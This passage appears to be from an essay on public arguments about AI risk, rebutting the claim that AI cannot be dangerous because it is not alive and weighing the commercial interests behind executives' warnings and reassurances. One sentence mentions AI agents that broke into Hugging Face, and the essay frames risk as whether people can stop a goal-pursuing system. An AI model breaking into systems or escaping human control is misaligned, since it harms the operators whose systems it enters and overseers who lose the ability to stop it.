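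But Andreessen also argued that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. His investments have no bearing on this argument, and anyone can find its flaw without knowing about them. A chess program isn't alive, but it will still take your queen, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive either. The argument about AI risk depends on whether a system acts in ways that reliably bring about some result, and whether people can stop it.

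The interests on the two sides aren't quite symmetrical. Industries have usually told the public that their products are harmless, so an executive's warning is less common and may deserve a little more credit. Critics who think that fear sells AI would deny this, and they may be right about some executives. But they should be equally ready to ask whether reassurance serves commercial interests. An investor who says that AI is harmless is also telling customers that it is safe to buy and lawmakers that it needs no new rules.
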